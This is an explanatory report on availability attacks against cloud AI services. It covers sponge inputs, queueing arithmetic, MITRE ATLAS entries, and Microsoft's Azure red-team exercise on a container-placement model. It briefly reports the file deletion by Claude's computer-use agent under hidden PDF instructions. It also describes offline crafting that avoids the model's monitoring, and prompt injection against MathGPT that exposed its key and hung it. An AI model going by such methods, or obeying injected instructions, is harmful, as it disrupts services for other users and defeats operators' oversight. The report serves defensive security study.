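# How adversarial inputs disrupt cloud AI services, and how monitoring can detect it

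## How a single input can slow down a shared AI service

An availability attack on a machine-learning service tries to make the service slow, costly or unreachable, whether or not its answers are wrong. The familiar method, which can be used against any online service, is to flood it with traffic. Machine-learning services are also vulnerable because the computation they spend on a request often depends on its content. With a few carefully chosen requests that look ordinary, an attacker can create a great deal of work or send other people's work to the wrong place. Researchers have built such inputs for translation systems, image recognition and language models. A Microsoft red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) used evasion examples, which are inputs that lead a model to a wrong output, against an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform.

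A cloud AI service has an interface, a model, a scheduler and a pool of hardware. The interface is usually an API, an address where a customer's program sends requests and receives answers. The model is the trained network that turns the input into a label, a translation or a paragraph of text. The scheduler sets the order in which requests run and assigns each one to a machine. The hardware is mostly graphics processors or similar accelerators, which are expensive, so requests from unrelated customers often run on the same chips.

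Cloud services share hardware most heavily when they run large language models. *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on a simulator for planning language-model capacity, divides each request into two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every decode step has to read the model's weights from memory again, so an accelerator serving only one request would be mostly idle. Operators therefore run many requests together in a batch. Each request also needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. Memory for these caches, more than computing speed, limits how many requests can share an accelerator, so a long request from one customer takes up room that several short ones could have used.

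### Wrong answers and slow answers

An evasion example, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a model gives the output they want. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels the object, even though people still recognise it. Simpler methods can also work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without mathematical optimisation.

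In NIST's taxonomy, evasion is an integrity violation, in which the attacker forces the system to produce predictions that suit the attacker's purpose. An availability breakdown is deliberate interference that stops other users or processes from getting "timely and reliable access" to the service. An attack can cause either harm without the other. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on speed and energy use, reports that many of these attacks preserve the model's prediction, often by design. An operator who tracks only accuracy would then see no sign of the slowdown.

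The same input can also cause both kinds of damage. If a service uses a model's output to allocate machines, a wrong output is an integrity failure in the model and an availability failure for everyone who needed those machines. Evasion examples, which most of the literature studies as a way to make a classifier give a false label, can therefore also contribute to outages.

### Offline crafting and online submission

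Offline crafting means preparing inputs on a stolen, public or rebuilt copy of the model, without querying the live service. Online submission means sending inputs to the live service, either to test and refine them or to cause the disruption. Only online submission leaves traces in the service's logs for defenders to find. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies on AI systems, notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it difficult for defenders to mitigate. Tests on the live service may also be hard to notice. In the technique that *ATLAS* calls Verify Attack, an attacker confirms that an input works with a minimal number of queries, or with none if an offline copy is available, and then chooses when to use it.

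How much an attacker can do offline depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its parameters, and calculate which small change to an input moves the output, or the amount of computation, furthest in the desired direction. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the responses. According to MITRE, black-box attacks are generally less effective and need more queries. They may also pass through an interface that the victim is monitoring. Recent methods of evading a classifier still typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Withholding confidence scores gives only limited protection against attacks on availability. Gu and colleagues describe attacks whose only feedback is the response time, which the attacker wants to maximise and any customer can measure.

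An outsider can gain some of the advantages of white-box access by using a proxy model in place of the target, such as a public model of the same family or a network trained on the target's answers. The attacker optimises inputs on the proxy and then submits them to the real service. Success depends on transfer, the extent to which an input crafted on one model also works on another. Transfer is uncertain, and NIST reports that it depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the proxy's complexity. A stolen copy of the production model removes most of this uncertainty, because the attacker can optimise inputs on the same network that will process them. The attacker still does not know the service's limits, its spare capacity or the other traffic on it.

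### Three routes to disruption

Many services use a model's prediction to assign work and resources. The prediction might set how much memory a job receives, or determine whether a small model's answer is good enough or a larger model should process the input again. An evasion example that changes this prediction can send work to machines that are already full, or reserve capacity for jobs that do not need it. The request itself may need little computation, since the damage comes from how the rest of the system uses the prediction. A similar fault can arise inside a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks that may sit on different devices. If an input steers all its tokens to the same sub-networks, some devices are overloaded while others sit idle.

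An adversarial input can slow a service by making the model perform far more computation than usual, even though the answer may be correct. Sponge examples, which are crafted to maximise the energy or time a model spends on them, work this way. Gu and colleagues find that much of the literature on these attacks shares a pattern they call intermediate-work amplification, in which an internal stage receives many more items than a normal input of the same kind would produce. In an object detector, the items are candidate boxes around possible objects. The detector compares overlapping boxes to discard duplicates, and in common implementations the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. In a language model, the items are output tokens, each of which requires one decode step, so an attacker can add work by making the answer longer. Networks with early exits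 stop computing once their confidence is high enough, so an input that keeps confidence low forces the full computation.

**Pressure on a shared queue or memory.** A request can also slow down others by holding up a shared queue or filling shared memory. If a server takes requests in order, one slow request delays all those behind it, which is called head-of-line blocking. If the key-value caches of a few long requests fill an accelerator's memory, the scheduler has to delay new requests or interrupt running ones. The attacker's own response time is a poor measure of such an attack because the delay falls on other customers. Gu and colleagues recommend measuring how long ordinary users wait during the attack and how many useful requests the service completes.

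These routes often combine. A misallocated job ends up in someone's queue, and an input that causes extra work occupies the hardware for longer. On a busy shared machine, that extra work makes other people wait, whereas on an idle, private machine it mostly adds cost.

### Why counting requests is not enough

The attacks in the survey by Gu and colleagues exhaust accelerator time, memory bandwidth or generated tokens by making each request cause a lot of work. A conventional denial-of-service attack exhausts bandwidth, connection tables or server sockets, usually through the volume of traffic, and operators respond with rate limits, traffic filters and spare capacity. A single well-formed request of normal size can pass every filter that checks request rates and payload sizes. The closest equivalents in older software are inputs that trigger a slow case in an algorithm, such as a text pattern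 that takes a search function a very long time to match.

The usual measure of this leverage is the amplification factor, the cost of an attack input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary input. Cost can mean time, energy, tokens or operations. Gu and colleagues define it as

AF = M(attack input) / median M(matched ordinary inputs)

where M is the chosen measure of cost. The matched inputs should run on the same model, hardware and settings, and they should resemble the attack input in task and normal length. Their choice matters a good deal, since a very cheap comparison input can make a small absolute increase look like a large factor.

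A factor measured at one stage is also a poor guide to how much the whole request slows down. In one case from the survey, the *Groundswell* attack on an object detector raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of roughly 188, while end-to-end time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of about 2.7. If stages run one after another, and one stage normally takes a share f of the total time, then making that stage take A times as long makes the whole request take 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. For example, if a stage that normally takes a tenth of the time takes 20 times as long, the whole request takes 2.9 times as long. Large factors in research papers need this correction before anyone uses them to predict an outage.

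### What a few expensive requests do to a queue

Sharing works in the opposite direction and can turn a modest amount of extra work into a long delay. Queueing theory gives an exact result for the simplest case, a single server that takes requests in order of arrival, where requests arrive at random and independently of each other. The mean time that a request waits before the server starts on it is

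W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the arrival rate in requests per second, and S is the service time, the number of seconds a request occupies the server. E denotes an average, so E[S²] is the average of the squared service times. The load ρ equals λE[S] and is the fraction of time the server is busy. In *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026) apply this formula to a language-model server with several types of query and note that the queue is stable only while ρ stays below one.

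Long requests have a disproportionate effect because the formula squares the service time. The chance that a new request arrives while another is being processed is proportional to the length of the one being processed, and on average the new request must wait for half of that length. A request's contribution to the wait therefore grows with the square of its length, and the average remaining time of the request in progress is λE[S²]/2. The new request must also wait for those already in line, which takes ρW on average. Adding the two gives W = λE[S²]/2 + ρW, and solving for W gives the formula.

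Suppose that every ordinary request takes 0.1 seconds and that five arrive per second. The load is 0.5, and the mean wait is 5 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.5), or 0.05 seconds. If the total number of requests stays the same but 1 percent of them take 6 seconds each, 60 times as long, one slow request arrives every twenty seconds on average. The average service time rises to 0.159 seconds and the load to 0.795. The average squared service time rises much further, from 0.01 to 0.3699. The mean wait for all requests, including ordinary ones, becomes 5 × 0.3699 / (2 × 0.205), or about 4.5 seconds, which is about 90 times as long as before.

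At 2 percent, the load reaches 1.09, which means that 1.09 seconds of work arrive every second. The server can't catch up, so the queue grows without limit, and after an hour the backlog is more than five minutes of work. The load reaches 1, the most the server can handle, at about 1.7 percent.

| Traffic | Requests per second | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 s |
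| 1 percent cost 60 times as much | 5 | 0.795 | about 4.5 s |
| 2 percent cost 60 times as much | 5 | 1.09 | grows without limit |
| Flood of ordinary requests | 7.95 | 0.795 | about 0.19 s |

The flood in the last row keeps the server as busy as the 1 percent attack does, but it needs 59 percent more traffic and produces a wait of only a fifth of a second. To raise the mean wait to 4.5 seconds with ordinary requests, an attacker would have to nearly double the traffic, which any request counter would register. With expensive inputs, the request rate stays at five per second throughout. At 1 percent, even the number of completed requests is unchanged, because the server still keeps up on average. The attack changes the time per request, the load and the waiting times, especially tail latency, the response time that 95 or 99 percent of requests stay within (P95 and P99). Bharadwaj and colleagues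 observe that tail latency can also deteriorate in ordinary operation long before a service reaches its maximum throughput.

Real services differ from this model in ways that both help and hurt the attacker, most importantly in having many servers. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning tool for fleets of graphics processors, treats each pool of processors as a queue with several servers. A request waits only if all of them are busy, so a single slow request does much less harm. The attacker also has to send more expensive requests to a larger pool. On a hundred such servers at the same load, 1 percent of the traffic is five expensive requests per second. Uneven service times still increase waits in a pool. In the approximation that the tool uses, the P99 wait contains the factor (1 + C²)/2, where C² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. In the example above,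 C² rises from 0 to about 13.6 when 1 percent of requests become expensive, which raises the factor from 0.5 to 7.3. The tipping point is still 1.7 percent because it depends only on the average work per server.

Batching also makes the delay harder to predict, because a language-model server advances many requests at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues apply the single-server queue only to the admission of prompts for prefill, whereas an unusually long answer causes delay after that stage, by enlarging the batch and holding memory. Timeouts and output limits would also cut off the requests that use the most computation. The queue arithmetic explains how a delay can arise under constant traffic, but predicting its size on a particular service requires measurements from that service.

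### How MITRE ATLAS classifies these attacks

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS splits this subject across several entries. One of them, Evade AI Model, covers crafted data that prevent a model from correctly identifying what the data contain, as well as deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic material. The definition describes the model's mistake but doesn't specify the consequence. ATLAS lists the final step of the Azure exercise under this entry, so a defender who searches the catalogue only for denial of service could miss the case.

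The entry "Denial of AI Service" covers degrading or shutting down a service. It describes floods of requests and notes that AI systems are expensive bottlenecks because they need specialised computing hardware. It also covers inputs that attackers craft to demand "heavy amounts of useless compute". Floods and single inputs that demand heavy compute share this entry, although they call for different monitoring.

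Cost Harvesting has a different aim, financial harm to the operator. The attacker drives the service beyond its normal capacity so that the bill rises, and automatic scaling can make matters worse by renting more machines to meet the false demand. On 30 March 2026 MITRE added three sub-techniques, which separate the methods more clearly than the older entries do:

- Excessive Queries are large numbers of normal or simple requests, without any specially crafted content.
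- Resource-Intensive Queries are inputs that attackers design to need more computation, such as very long prompts, requests for very long outputs, or sponge examples. MITRE warns that a few of these may be harder to detect and block than a flood.
- Agentic Resource Consumption applies to AI agents, systems in which a model calls tools and takes several steps by itself. The attacker induces the agent to make needless tool calls or to keep delegating tasks to itself in a loop.

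Cost Harvesting and Denial of AI Service differ mainly in the attacker's intent, which defenders can rarely determine from logs. MITRE lists saturated queues, latency spikes and unavailability among the possible effects of Cost Harvesting. A defender who finds a few very compute-intensive requests in a congested queue could reasonably classify them as either, and the technical response would be much the same.

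The catalogue also labels each technique's maturity. It labels Evade AI Model "Realized", Denial of AI Service "Demonstrated", and Cost Harvesting and its three sub-techniques "Feasible".

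## The Microsoft red-team exercise on an internal Azure service

ATLAS lists Microsoft's Azure exercise as case AML.CS0010. Two short public accounts appear to describe it. The first is a catalogue entry, released by Microsoft and MITRE in October 2020, that lists the steps but omits what the model did. The second is a February 2021 conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, by Hyrum Anderson, then principal architect of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. He described an attack on a model that assigned computing jobs to physical machines, and explained how a bad assignment could deprive other users of processor time and memory.

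### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

The catalogue entry appeared in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS. Microsoft and MITRE created the matrix with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. They wrote it for security analysts, who generally regarded attacks on machine learning as a problem for the future. In a Microsoft survey of 28 businesses, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

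The matrix copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods intruders use against corporate networks. Each column is a tactic, such as reconnaissance, and lists the techniques that serve it. In the first draft, which MITRE kept in the project's public repository, orange marks techniques specific to machine learning and white marks those from ATT&CK. The drafters included both because they had found real attackers using either kind alone or combining them, as the red team did in the Azure exercise.

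The draft describes its entries as behaviours that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems. It warns that the matrix is a first attempt and offers no way to rank risks. An entry is therefore evidence that a method has worked, but not of how likely a real attacker is to use it.

### The exercise step by step

The current edition of ATLAS divides the exercise into eight steps, which MITRE describes in a sentence each:

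1. The team carried out reconnaissance to gather information about the target model.
2. It entered the network with a valid account.
3. It found the model file, which stores the trained parameters, and the training data it needed.
4. It moved the model and data out of the network by "traditional means", which suggests ordinary methods of copying files.
5. Working offline with the model and data, it crafted evasion examples. ATLAS classifies this step as white-box optimisation.
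6. It gained access to the live model through an exposed API.
7. It submitted the examples to the API to verify that they worked on the production system.
8. It replayed the examples against the service and achieved its goals.

Any intruder might log in with someone else's account, look for valuable files and copy them. Only the steps of crafting, verifying and replaying the adversarial inputs depend on the target being a machine-learning model.

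The original entry, in MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020), is shorter. It describes the offline work as a methodical search for adversarial examples and mentions neither the removal of files nor a separate verification step. It also says the replay "helped achieve this goal", which is weaker than the current wording. By March 2023, AVID's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, listed the removal of data among the conventional techniques in the exercise. The steps MITRE added later deserve somewhat less weight than the original ones, because MITRE may have added them as much to fit the case to newer categories as to report new information.

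### The model in Anderson's talk

Anderson spoke at USENIX Enigma, a security conference, on 2 February 2021. Most of the public detail comes from Dark Reading's news report on the talk, *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*. The target was a web portal where users requested computing resources. A model behind the portal decided which physical machine, or host, would run each container or virtual machine. A virtual machine is an emulated computer with its own operating system, while a container is a lighter package that holds a program and its files but shares the host's operating system. Both let one host serve many users.

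The team began with working credentials, assuming an attacker could get them through phishing or from an employee who reused a password. It then found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the data collection process. This was enough to build a proxy model, which Anderson called a "poor man's" version and thought was probably not identical to the production model.

The team used the proxy to search offline for resource requests that would produce an oversubscribed host, meaning one whose jobs together need more than the hardware can supply. It then logged in through a different account and provisioned resources with a container image that made those requests. Anderson explained that the team could then cause what cloud engineers call a noisy-neighbour problem by running programs that used a lot of processor time and memory, which would deny service to other containers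 on the same host.

A proxy is especially useful against this kind of model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls machine-learning systems "invisible" when their operation is not apparent to ordinary users, as with a network manager that allocates bandwidth. Users of such a system may not know whether their actions changed anything, or when and why a change occurred. Someone who requests a container normally gets one without learning how full the host is or which alternatives the model rejected. Trial and error on the live service would therefore be slow and hard to interpret, whereas an attacker can see a proxy's decision immediately.

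### One exercise or two

It is an inference that the two accounts describe the same exercise. They differ on how the team obtained a model to work on. MITRE says the team found the production model's file, while Anderson says the team built an approximate copy from readable data. MITRE also describes an exposed API, whereas Dark Reading describes a web portal.

The people involved are the best evidence that the accounts describe the same exercise. MITRE's first draft credits the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team, Anderson's group. A later edit replaced both names with "Microsoft". In a June 2021 Security Unlocked interview, *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect*, Anderson recalled an early engagement with the Azure red team that was already partly public. Two colleagues, whom the transcript calls Kathy and Susie, found the model, and Anderson worked out how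 to break it. The draft lists Anderson, Kathy Vu and Suzy Shapperle among its Microsoft contributors.

The events also happen in the same order, with the valid account first, then the offline search, then the live requests. The team may have found a model file but needed to rebuild the model to run it elsewhere, or MITRE may have simplified what happened in its one-sentence steps. Microsoft may also have run two similar exercises. If there was only one, it probably took place between about the end of 2019, when Anderson joined the company, and October 2020.

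The disagreement matters for judging how difficult the attack was. The team could rely on its attack transferring to the live model only if it had the production file rather than an approximate copy. The 2023 paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with full access. Those figures come from other systems, so they don't predict the result on Azure, but they suggest that the check on the live model would have mattered much more to a team that had only a copy.

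### How a wrong prediction can overload a host

Cloud operators often assign jobs to hosts according to expected use, because most customers use less than they reserve. This saves hardware, but it makes the service depend on the forecast of use. The following example is invented, and its numbers do not come from Microsoft.

A host has 64 processor cores. The placement model expects each container of a certain kind to use 2 cores, so the scheduler puts 32 of them on the host, and the forecast exactly fills it. Each container is allowed to use up to 4 cores, but few ever do. An attacker finds requests that the model also places on this host with a forecast of 2 cores. Eight of the 32 containers belong to the attacker, and each runs a program that uses 4 cores. Total demand is now

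24 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 80 cores

on a host that has 64. If the host divides processor time in proportion to demand, everyone gets 80 percent of what they want. The other 24 containers get 1.6 cores each instead of 2. A ten-minute calculation that can use both cores fully now takes twelve and a half minutes. A container that needs both cores to keep up with incoming requests falls behind, and after an hour it has a backlog equal to twelve minutes of arrivals.

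The attacker never exceeds the 4-core limit. The damage comes from the difference between forecast and actual use. If the model had forecast 4 cores for each of the attacker's eight containers, or 32 cores in total, the scheduler would have added only 16 ordinary containers and sent the other eight to another host.

The outcome also depends on where the attacker's containers land and how the host shares its processors:

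| Invented case | Demand on each 64-core host | Cores for each ordinary container |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 containers use 2 cores | 64 | 2 |
| 8 of the 32 use 4, shares proportional to demand | 80 | 1.6 |
| 8 of the 32 use 4, equal share for every container | 80 | 2 |
| The 8 are spread over 8 full hosts, proportional shares | 66 | about 1.94 |

The same containers slow their neighbours by only about 3 percent when spread over eight hosts, so the attacker gains a lot from requests that the model places together. Equal shares remove the harm in this example, because the attacker's containers can't take more than 2 cores each while the others need theirs. Spare capacity also helps. If the operator placed only 28 containers on the host, leaving 8 cores free, four misjudged containers would use up the reserve and a fifth would overload the host.

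A memory shortage is harder to handle than a processor shortage. A host can give each program shorter turns on the processor, but it can't do the same with memory that programs are already using. Suppose the host also has 256 gigabytes of memory and the model predicts that each container will use 8. If the attacker's eight containers use 16 each, demand rises to 320 gigabytes. The operating system then has to move data to much slower storage or shut down programs, which may belong to someone else. Anderson mentioned both processor and memory use in the talk.

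### Why this counts as evasion

In the Azure exercise, the team sent requests for resources, aiming to make the system produce a bad placement. It did not have to get malicious content past a filter, which is what "evasion" usually brings to mind, as when a classifier labels a spam message harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues use the word in roughly this usual sense when they discuss systems that detect threats.

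The first draft of the Threat Matrix defined evasion more broadly, as modifying a query to get a desired response, possibly using an algorithm to find the right query. The exercise fits that definition because the team searched for requests that would make the model respond in a particular way. It was not a poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. According to Anderson, the team had read-only access to the training data and used it to build a copy of the model, leaving the production model unchanged.

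It is unclear how much this attack depended on machine learning. Noisy neighbours were a problem in shared computing before anyone used a model for placement, and any customer can rent a machine and run a demanding program on it. A fixed packing rule would also make mistakes if a job's later behaviour didn't match its request. The offline search meant the team did not have to start containers at random and hope that several would share a crowded host, because Anderson said it knew which requests "would guarantee an oversubscribed condition".

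Because the system used a trained model, the team had another way to learn how it made decisions. An attacker studying a fixed rule needs its code or must work the rule out from observation. With a trained model, the training data may be enough to build a useful substitute, even if the model itself is well protected. Staff who guard source code carefully may not realise that a table of old resource requests needs similar protection.

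### What offline work concealed

Anderson said one reason the team worked offline was that it didn't know what logging, monitoring or auditing was attached to the deployed model. Even with direct access, experiments on that model might have raised an alarm. Before using the live service, the team used the proxy to find a short list of requests that the team expected to work.

Someone reviewing the production model's log would have missed the whole search. The log could have contained the verification attempts and the final requests, but these may have looked like ordinary orders for computing resources. The harmful requests were also harder to connect to the earlier data collection because they came from a second user's account.

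Working offline did not hide everything the team did. The team still had to log in and read the data, and according to MITRE it also copied files out of the network. Those actions can leave records in login and storage systems, which people other than the model's developers may monitor. The team may not have needed so much secrecy, because MITRE observed in 2020 that production machine-learning systems had little or no logging and alerting for their use.

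### Where access control would have broken the chain

Ordinary access control could have stopped the exercise in two places before the offline search began. The first was the login, where multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a phished or reused password would not have been enough. However, more elaborate phishing can capture these codes too, and multi-factor authentication does not stop employees from abusing their own accounts.

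Restricting access to the training data would probably have been more effective. A person who orders containers through a portal does not need to read the data behind the placement model. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access its work requires, the team could have logged in but would have found nothing to build a proxy from. The same rule would have protected the model file mentioned in MITRE's description of the exercise. The team could still have experimented on the live service, but with much poorer feedback and a greater chance of detection.

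Once the model or the data had left the network, access control could not affect the offline search. Limiting who could call the model's API would have made direct verification harder, but requests could still have reached the model through the portal, which normally passes on every permitted request. The final requests came from an account with permission to make them, so stopping them requires checking the model's decisions or the resources the containers later use.

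*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* similarly argues that white-box attacks are most likely after a conventional security failure has exposed the model or its data, so hardening a model against adversarial inputs is a second line of defence. The Azure exercise fits this pattern. The paper also recommends limiting how long an attack stays useful, for example by retraining the model every quarter. Retraining could stop a stored set of requests from working, but an attacker who could still read the training data could rebuild the proxy.

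### What Microsoft did not publish

Microsoft never named the service, and it published no success rate for the examples on either the proxy or the production model. It also did not disclose how long the exercise took or how many requests the team sent. There is no public measurement of the harm, such as the number of overloaded hosts, the slowdown in other containers or the length of any outage. Without these figures, nobody can calculate an amplification factor or compare the exercise numerically with later attacks.

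It is also unclear how far the team went on the live system. MITRE states that the team verified the examples in production and achieved its goals by replaying them. Dark Reading reports that the team provisioned resources through a second account, but Anderson said only that it "could" then cause the final overload. The team reportedly ran the attack against an offline version of the system to avoid harming real customers. These accounts are compatible if the team confirmed the placement on the live service and demonstrated the damage elsewhere, but no public account confirms that it did so.

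Such caution would be good practice. In July 2026, MITRE added guidance recommending that AI red teams plan destructive tests for isolated environments, define measures of operational impact in advance, and document both successful and unsuccessful attacks. A table of these measures and attacks for the Azure exercise would resolve most of the open questions.

The lack of detail has affected how researchers use the case. MITRE's 2020 page lists its source as "None". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* reviewed the ATLAS case studies but left out those without another detailed reference, and the Azure exercise is not among the eight cases it examined. Members of Microsoft's AI red team later wrote in SC Media that they had made their process, taxonomy of failures and tools public. These help others run similar tests, but they can't replace results from this one. The exercise is credible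 evidence that a skilled team with inside access could find a way to disrupt the service, but it offers little basis for estimating how large the disruption would be or how well an outsider would do.

### Anderson's lessons

The main lesson in the abstract of Anderson's talk is that conventional measures such as access control and permissions are still the most important protection for machine-learning systems. Outside security products, Anderson found little awareness of the vulnerabilities and a security posture of "nearly zero". A placement model, for example, can escape attention because its developers are likely to judge it by how well it uses hardware and may not expect an attacker to design a resource request.

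Anderson also argued that a model is not safe just because outsiders cannot reach it directly. The public had no direct access to the placement model, but its decisions affected everyone whose containers ran on the hosts it filled. An attacker could reach the model through the portal and cause damage downstream.

Another complaint was that academic research often fails to meet business needs. Researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, yet almost 90 percent of organisations in a recent survey said they weren't equipped to protect their models. That matches the 25 out of 28 in Microsoft's own survey, a small sample for a claim about industry as a whole. Apruzzese and colleagues later cited the talk to support the point that red teams often succeed through security gaps unrelated to machine learning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI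 Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's later red-team work, likewise advises testing the whole system, because an attack that works on an isolated model may not work in production.

In the interview with Security Unlocked, Anderson distinguished risk, a weakness that someone could exploit, from threat, people who are actually exploiting it. He considered the risk widespread but saw the threat only in niches such as fraud and content moderation. Attackers there mostly guessed, and they had no reason to use a search algorithm while guessing still worked. He did not present the exercise as proof that criminals were already running similar attacks.

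Anderson advised data-science teams to protect the data and the model, and to run sanity checks on the model's output. One such check would make sure that the model was not over-provisioning a host. In the invented example, the attacker's eight containers and 16 others would together keep all 64 cores busy. A scheduler that checked measured use as well as the forecast would detect this and send the next container elsewhere. The attacker could get around this check by keeping the eight containers idle until the host was full, so the operator would also have to limit how much each container can take from its neighbours after placement.

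## What other published exercises and incident records report

The Azure exercise has few public counterparts. Of the 68 case studies in the July 2026 edition of ATLAS, MITRE classes 50 as exercises and 18 as incidents. PromptRiskDB mirrors the catalogue, and its *Denial of AI Service* page links that technique to only two cases: the maths application MathGPT and a set of attacks on chatbot desktop programs. The Azure exercise is not among them because MITRE lists it under evasion. Other evasion cases could also have involved outages that this page doesn't count.

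### Evasion without an outage

In February 2020 the Azure Red Team tested a new Microsoft product for running AI at the edge, meaning on devices near the source of the data rather than in a central data centre. According to MITRE, which lists the exercise as AML.CS0011, the team sent queries to the public version of the model and studied the outputs. It then built an automated system that kept altering a picture until the model misclassified it. People could not see the alterations in the final picture. A search of this kind typically makes a small change, checks whether the model's output has moved towards the desired mistake, and keeps the change if it has.

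The records report no slowdown. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion*, misclassification is the only impact listed, and AVID (2023) files the case under adversarial examples and information leaks. An ordinary image classifier would not be expected to slow down, because it performs the same operations on every picture of a given size, whatever label it produces. A wrong label disrupts a service only if another component acts on it, as the scheduler did in the Azure exercise.

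The search probably adds little traffic. MITRE doesn't say how many queries this exercise used, but according to NIST, recent methods typically use fewer than 1,000. Even 1,000 queries spread over an hour would average one every 3.6 seconds. It is also unclear where the public version of the model ran. If it ran on Microsoft's servers, the logs could have shown a long series of nearly identical pictures, but if the team ran its own copy, the search was as hard to detect as the offline work in the Azure exercise.

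In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, queried commercial translation services to build a copy of nearly the same quality. They used the copy to craft adversarial inputs, which they submitted to Google Translate and Systran. MITRE records that the inputs changed chosen words, produced vulgar translations and made the services drop sentences. Dropping sentences would, if anything, reduce a service's computation, because it generates fewer tokens.

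MITRE's red team followed much the same steps as Microsoft's when it attacked a commercial face identification service. The team used a valid account, trained a proxy model on open data, and designed a printed pattern that made the live service return wrong identities that the team had chosen. As in Microsoft's exercise, the attack caused wrong answers but no reported outage.

### MathGPT and the program that never ended

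The clearest case in ATLAS of an input that stopped an AI application is AML.CS0016, which involved MathGPT. MathGPT was a public web application on Streamlit, a platform for small programs written in Python. It sent users' maths questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was poor at exact arithmetic but could write code. GPT-3 turned each question into a Python program, and the application ran the program and displayed both the code and the answer.

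Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tested the application on 28 January 2023, suspecting that it ran whatever code GPT-3 wrote. Stumpp used prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model. A harmless request confirmed the suspicion. Another made the application display its environment variables, stored settings that included the secret key to its GPT-3 account. A third led GPT-3 to write a program with an endless loop, and the application stopped responding while running it. The host eventually restarted, but MITRE does not specify whether a person or an automatic process restarted it.

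MITRE classes the case as an exercise, but the application was live, so other visitors may have lost access too. The record does not include the length of the outage or the number of people it affected.

GPT-3 probably did no unusual work, because a program that never ends can be a few lines long and take about as many tokens to write as one that answers a simple question. The application reached GPT-3 through an API, so the loop ran on the application's own host and not on the accelerators that ran the model. The amplification factor would be close to 1 if measured in output tokens, but would have no upper limit if measured in the host's processor time. The cause was unbounded execution of generated code, so a cap on the length of the model's answers would not have prevented it.

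A request that never finishes permanently blocks a server that handles one request at a time, and eight such requests block a pool of eight servers. A time limit makes the attack much harder to sustain. If the application stops every program after 10 seconds, an attacker has to send six of these requests a minute to keep one server busy, and the server recovers soon after the requests stop.

After Stumpp reported the problem, the MathGPT and Streamlit teams filtered certain prompts and replaced the exposed key. Replacing the key stopped anyone with the old one from using up the application's GPT-3 budget, which could also have taken the application offline.

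The filter is a weaker fix because different wording can produce the same program. An innocent question can also produce an endless loop, for example if GPT-3 writes a program that searches for a number that doesn't exist. Inspecting each program before running it would catch obvious loops but not all of them, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. A time limit can stop a program without determining whether it would finish. In July 2026 MITRE added advice to limit execution time, memory and computation across the whole workflow, because one request may start several model calls or other actions.

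### Lockouts, deletions and stolen capacity

The second case PromptRiskDB lists under denial of service, AIKatz, concerns one person's access to a chatbot. Lumia Security showed that an attacker who already controls someone's computer can copy a login token from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot desktop apps and use it to act as the victim.

MITRE lists two ways the attacker could then deny service. The attacker could delete the victim's chats, including new ones as they open, or send so many messages that the provider bans the victim's account under its anti-bot limits. MITRE presents both as possibilities and does not report that Lumia carried out either. None of the companies treated the findings as a serious flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack did not bypass a security boundary.

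Other ATLAS cases involve a loss of availability without overload. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden instructions in a PDF could make Claude's computer-use agent delete the user's files. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, its Twitter chatbot, within 24 hours of launch because a coordinated group of users had led it to produce abusive messages. Measuring processor load would not have predicted that shutdown.

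Criminals also use stolen credentials to run language models at someone else's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. MITRE cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that unauthorised use of a single Claude 2.x model could cost up to $46,000 a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills.

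These requests need no special design, since the thieves or their customers want the answers. The requests could still use up a quota and make the service unavailable to its owner, but the published estimates cover money lost, not requests refused.

### What Microsoft reported in 2025

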